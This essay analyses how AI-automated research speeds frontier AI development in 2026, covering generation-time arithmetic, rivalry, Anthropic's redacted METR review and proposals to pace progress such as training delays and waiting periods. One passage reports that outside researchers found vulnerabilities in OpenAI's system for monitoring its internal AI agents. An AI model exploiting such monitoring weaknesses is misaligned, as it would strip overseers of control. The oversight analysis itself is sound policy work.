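The calibration leaves out how long each turn of the loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity, where capability goes to infinity by a fixed date. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat feedback as continuous, so any acceleration strong enough to follow a power law ends in a singularity. AI development goes in steps, since a company has to build a better AI system before that system can help with the next one.

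Growth in steps becomes singular only if the gains add up without limit and infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. Suppose the first step takes six weeks and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … weeks, which never exceeds 12 weeks, so even a constant gain at each step would take capability to infinity within that time.

Now suppose the steps take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 weeks, so that the nth takes 6/n weeks. The steps still shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The first ten take about 18 weeks and the first thousand about 45. In this case, no finite gain per step, however large, can produce a singularity.

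Real steps will stop shrinking long before they reach zero, because training and testing take time. Progress can still be extremely fast. If each step takes a month and makes AI research 1.5 times as productive, research becomes about 130 times as productive in a year. Ord's result rules out infinity, but it is little reassurance that society would have much time between AGI and ASI.

METR learned that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, or one every month or two. Moonshot, by comparison, had been releasing its major models about six months apart.

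The time between models can be much shorter than the generation time, because a company can work on several models at once. If each model takes four months to design and train, and the company starts one every six weeks, it finishes one every six weeks. But when a finished model helps to design a successor, that successor still takes another four months. The delay may be somewhat shorter, since a finished model can help with the last stages of training runs already under way. Three finishing dates also aren't enough to tell whether the generation time is getting shorter.

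The doubled pace that METR found doesn't settle this either, because a company can double its pace by producing twice as many models with the usual gain from each, or the usual number with twice the gain. In the first case, the feedback delay may be shorter while the reproduction number stays the same. In the second, the feedback may be stronger.

Public release dates are an even poorer guide, because a company's own researchers can use its models earlier.

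### Whether rivalry makes companies delegate more

The best evidence that competition matters inside these companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says its supporters include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But a company without rivals would also have good reason to adopt automated research.

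Even a monopolist will use AI to save money if a model can write and run an experiment for less than the cost of a researcher's time. Competition makes a difference when AI is faster but not cheaper. For example, an experiment might take a researcher a week and cost $5,000, while a group of AI agents could do it in one night for $8,000. A monopolist would pay the extra $3,000 only if getting the result earlier was worth that much. A company that might lose customers to a rival's next model would be more willing to pay it.

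OpenAI's 100-fold increase may include spending of this kind, since OpenAI could have used those chips to serve customers instead. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI paid for the AI's work with what it would have paid people to do the same work, and OpenAI has published neither figure.

Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, probably more because Claude improved than because rivalry grew. Competition was already fierce in February, and it can't have intensified anything like 26-fold by August.

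Differences between the companies also suggest that rivalry is not the main thing that determines how much a company gains from automated research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete in the same market, but in the autumn of 2026 one was advancing at about twice its old pace and the other had found no significant speed-up. The comparison is imperfect, because the two companies measured different things and Google, which has other sources of income, may feel less pressure.

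Rivalry may still determine how soon a company uses its models' abilities. Suppose a monopolist would have handed over the same work three months later than Anthropic did. If the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude grew at a steady percentage rate from 1% in February to 26% in August, it was about 5% in May, so Claude would have led only 5% of the monopolist's research in August. That gap in internal feedback is large, but the monopolist would reach 26% in November and stay three months behind. Rivalry that only makes companies delegate sooner in this way can't bring AGI forward by more than three months.

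The effect would be larger if competition permanently changed what companies delegate. A racing company might let AI choose which experiments to run, while a monopolist might always leave that choice to people. The racing company would then have higher operational closure at every level of AI ability, provided the AI chose well.

On Tadepalli's estimates, delegating more work to AI would not help much by itself, because the return on the share of tasks AI can do is already well above 1. The work done per chip is more likely to be the bottleneck. Price competition might increase it, since a developer that makes its models cheaper to run for customers can also run more AI researchers on the same chips. A monopolist short of chips would also want more work from each chip, though perhaps less urgently.

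Competition for staff may also lead companies to use more AI in their research. When rivals bid up researchers' pay, AI becomes cheaper by comparison, so a company has more reason to use it even if it isn't trying to be first.

There is less evidence on review. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use. This is some evidence that OpenAI had expanded delegation faster than oversight, but a company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. Attributing them to competition would require evidence that OpenAI knew of the weaknesses and went ahead because it feared falling behind.

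### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information, and that it might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

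Both reasons assume that rivals could use the information, so Anthropic evidently expects transfer. The commercial reason is also direct evidence that competition gives Anthropic a reason to block transfer, because a company with no competitors would have no commercial secrets to protect from them. The safety reason could apply even to a company that didn't care about its market share.

Knowing how to organise research around AI may be especially valuable to a rival, because the rival then gets more from every later model, which strengthens its internal feedback. Copying an ordinary algorithmic improvement gives it a better model only once.

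In the earlier example of two developers, the leader has internal feedback of 0.9 and the follower 0.7, and the follower learns from the leader at a strength of 0.5. If the leader learns from the follower at a strength of only 0.05, the network reproduction number is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. If the follower then learned the leader's methods of automating research and raised its internal feedback to 0.8, the number would rise to 1.02, even though the flows between the two companies hadn't changed. By keeping such methods secret, Anthropic may be weakening the network's feedback while its own gets stronger.

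Despite the redactions, rivals now know that an outside group with access to internal data thinks AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, and that the group saw no major obstacle in the coming year. As with the announcement of o1, that knowledge alone can help them, and it may persuade them to put more chips into automated research.

Secrecy also makes oversight harder. METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the public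 account. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company's information. If Congress kept the material confidential, the government could judge the danger without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals.

Anthropic also sells the models that speed up its own research. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models as part of a deal over computing power. If so, each better Claude model that Anthropic shares makes a direct rival's researchers more productive. Anthropic can keep an advantage by using its newest models internally before it sells them, but income from sales pays for the chips that train the next ones.

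## Attempts in 2026 to slow the race

If competition has brought AGI and ASI closer, reducing it should delay them. In the second half of 2026, several leaders of the race proposed ways to slow it, and forecasters estimated how much delay some of these proposals would cause.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about one employee in ten), 350 from OpenAI (about one in 30) and 199 from Google DeepMind (about one in 50).

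Many of the signers want something milder than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Pacing would limit the feedback and leave ordinary research effort alone.

In September, Amodei went further. He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of three rival developers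 supported him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's Global Times newspaper called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

On November 30, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

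Competition had not prevented an earlier short pause. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

### Less effort or a longer delay

Anthropic's steps affect different parts of the feedback loop:

| Step | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Feedback delay, once |
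| Wait 14 days (or 60–90 days by law) before a new model helps with capabilities research | Feedback delay, for every new model |
| Move staff from capabilities to alignment and security | Research effort |
| Protect model weights better against theft | Transfer |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Transfer, and income |

The waits don't change the reproduction number, because they only postpone the help that a new model gives.

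Moving staff out of capabilities work reduces research effort, though probably not by much. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people out of its main capabilities teams. If they made up a tenth of everyone working on capabilities, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier estimate, total effort would fall by about 3%.

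When Anthropic holds back a release, rivals have no new model to distil. But Anthropic's own researchers can keep using the model, so holding it back slows the company's internal feedback only by reducing its income.

In the race models, a promise to slow down influences rivals only if they believe it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on October 26. The article accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to trust because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts.

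### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, used its model of AI development to estimate the announcements' effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

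*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), he acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

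Both could be right, because a product can be delayed more than the research behind it. Customers may get the next model almost six weeks late. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can look for better algorithms, improve existing models through post-training, and perhaps run experiments on chips meant for the pretraining run. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have found since November. The researchers lose only the extra help the new model would have given them during the delay.

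Suppose the new model would make research 7% faster than the old one does. In 42 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 39.3 days with the new one, so it loses 2.7 days. Lifland's estimate corresponds to a speedup of about 5–8%.

That seems small for a new generation of models. If the new model were five points better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each point made research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the delay would set research back about two weeks. The lower figure makes sense if post-training can produce most of the same gains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that post-training alone could already turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

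Rivals are a separate reason why one company's pause gains little time. If Anthropic is ahead, the date when somebody first reaches a dangerous capability can't slip by more than Anthropic's lead over the next developer. The table below separates the two causes. It assumes that rivals keep to their old pace and that 2.5 days is the loss to Anthropic's own progress:

| Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival | Delay if Anthropic stops all capabilities research for six weeks | Delay if it postpones only the pretraining run |
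|---|---|---|
| No rival | 42 days | 2.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 2.5 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.5 days |
| None | 0 days | 0 days |

Continuing research inside Anthropic alone removes 39.5 of the 42 days. Other developers reduce the remaining 2.5 days only if one of them is less than 2.5 days behind. If Anthropic stopped its research entirely, rivals would become the main problem, because one that was a week behind would cancel 35 of the 42 days.

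### Waiting for every new model

A wait that applies to every model gains more time than a single longer delay. Lifland estimates its effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

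| Wait | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

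The total delay is much shorter than the wait multiplied by the number of new models. Gould and Bostock explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Burtsev's equation gives a rough rule for how much time this costs. The boost that AI gives to research, e^Φ, depends on AI's ability at an earlier date, and a waiting period moves that date further back. For a short wait, the delay to a milestone is approximately

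wait × ln(growth in AI's boost before the milestone)

A 14-day wait postpones a milestone by about 15 days if the boost triples before the milestone, and by about 32 days if the boost grows tenfold. Later milestones are therefore delayed more than earlier ones. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay corresponds to a boost that grows about 14-fold. The rule overstates the effect of long waits, which may be why their 60-day wait adds only 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for the 14-day wait.

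The rule also shows why Amodei calls the wait a control rod, after the part that restrains a nuclear reactor. If AI's boost hardly grows, developers lose almost nothing by waiting. The faster progress would otherwise accelerate, the more time the wait gains.

Even so, 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, but a few months could still matter if the milestones are close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates its own research in 2027 at somewhat under half, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. The project has also discussed a much stricter rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

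annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to enforce such a rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Training could continue in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would accumulate better algorithms that they hadn't yet used.

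### A verified agreement between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a far longer delay than any of these. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The agreement prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It also makes research transparent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 scenario's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and under verification.

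The ten-year delay comes from a deliberate limit on automated research, which would slow even a developer with no rivals, so it doesn't measure how much competition has shortened the path to superintelligence. If rivalry ended without such a limit, the remaining developer would still want to automate its research wherever that saved money, and the delay might be far shorter.

Transparency also makes the transfer of research between developers as strong as possible, while the agreement keeps effort and internal feedback down. If a government later abandoned the limits, every developer would already have the others' methods, and the network reproduction number could be higher than before the agreement. However, Gan's model suggests that full publication would remove much of the reason to hurry.

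Lifland argues that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

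The politics are the weakest part of the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. The scenario still shows how strong an agreement would have to be to gain a decade instead of a few months.

### What piles up during a pause

A common objection to pauses is that they create an overhang. Chips and ideas accumulate while developers can't use them, and progress jumps when the pause ends.

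Anthropic's delayed training run is a small example, since the ideas that accumulate before January are the main reason it costs so little time. A larger example, with invented numbers, shows what happens over a year. AI normally gains one point a month on some index. Governments ban new frontier training for 12 months, but work on algorithms continues at 70% of its old speed. When the ban ends, developers have 8.4 points of unused progress, which for simplicity they apply at once:

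| Level reached | Without the ban | With the ban | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point above today | Month 1 | Month 12 | 11 months |
| 6 points | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| 12 points | Month 12 | Month 15.6 | 3.6 months |
| 24 points | Month 24 | Month 27.6 | 3.6 months |

No level arrives earlier than it would have without the ban. But if the danger begins at 12 points, a one-year ban delays it by less than four months, and society has to deal with more than eight months of progress at once.

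Different rules for slowing AI development let developers build up different kinds of unused capacity. Larsen and colleagues discuss this in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Such a limit would leave developers with unused algorithms. If a rule instead moved computing power from capabilities research to other work, companies could quickly move it back. A waiting period leaves them with a finished model better than the one they are using.

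Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused ideas can leak to other developers or be stolen. If followers caught up during a pause, the race afterwards would be closer, and each developer might work harder than it would have without the pause. A pause could therefore, in principle, make a later milestone arrive sooner.

They nevertheless support the perplexity limit. It would still slow progress while it lasted. An overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limits gradually or keeping them in place. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that a smaller overhang builds up.

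The value of a slowdown also depends on how well people would use the extra time. If alignment research needs more capable models to study, a year with the same models may be worth less than a year of ordinary progress. Amodei, however, calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well.

### The fear that rivals won't stop

Amodei accepts that China limits how far democracies can slow down. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead. David Sacks, who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, draws a stronger conclusion from Chinese competition. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

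If China kept its old pace, a 60-day wait that delayed American superintelligence by 126 days would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead, or just under half of a nine-month lead.

But Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding close behind another to avoid the wind. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

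Restrictions on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and each further improvement in ability requires a multiple of the previous computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that halving the computing power used to train a model lowers its score by about 4.5 index points. OpenAI gained about a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss would equal four or five months of progress at that rate.

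These estimates depend on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which can't be determined from the record of a steady lag. If most of their progress comes from their own work, they would keep advancing during an American pause and the American lead would shrink.

Suppose a law let an American company sell a new model to customers abroad but made it wait 60 days before using the model for its own research. A Chinese developer with access could then use the model to build a successor before the American company could. To prevent this, the law would have to delay release as well, or at least keep rivals from using the model for research.

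Rivalry between American companies creates a similar fear. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision may discourage recklessness among competitors, but one careless company could also lead OpenAI to weaken its precautions.

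### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has also questioned Anthropic's motives for warning about AI. In October 2025, he accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means obtaining rules that protect a company from competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) concludes that Clark and Amodei are sincere and that the dispute reflects a real disagreement about the technology.

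A sincere company can still propose rules that help it. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, and could keep new competitors out. The waiting period is harder to explain by self-interest because, as Amodei describes it, it would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would therefore mainly slow the leading companies and help others catch up.

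Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Even a well-intentioned slowdown would postpone medical and economic benefits as well as dangers. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think the government should prepare for a slowdown but not begin one yet. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the disadvantages, especially if governments wrote bad rules. They propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation in advance. A company that crossed one would have to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

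The law may also arrive too late. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader estimated that a new pacing law would take four to six years to become enforceable, counting the time to pass it, set up an agency and write regulations. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. If the first reader is right, a law proposed in late 2026 would take effect between 2030 and 2032. In the project's scenario without an agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030.
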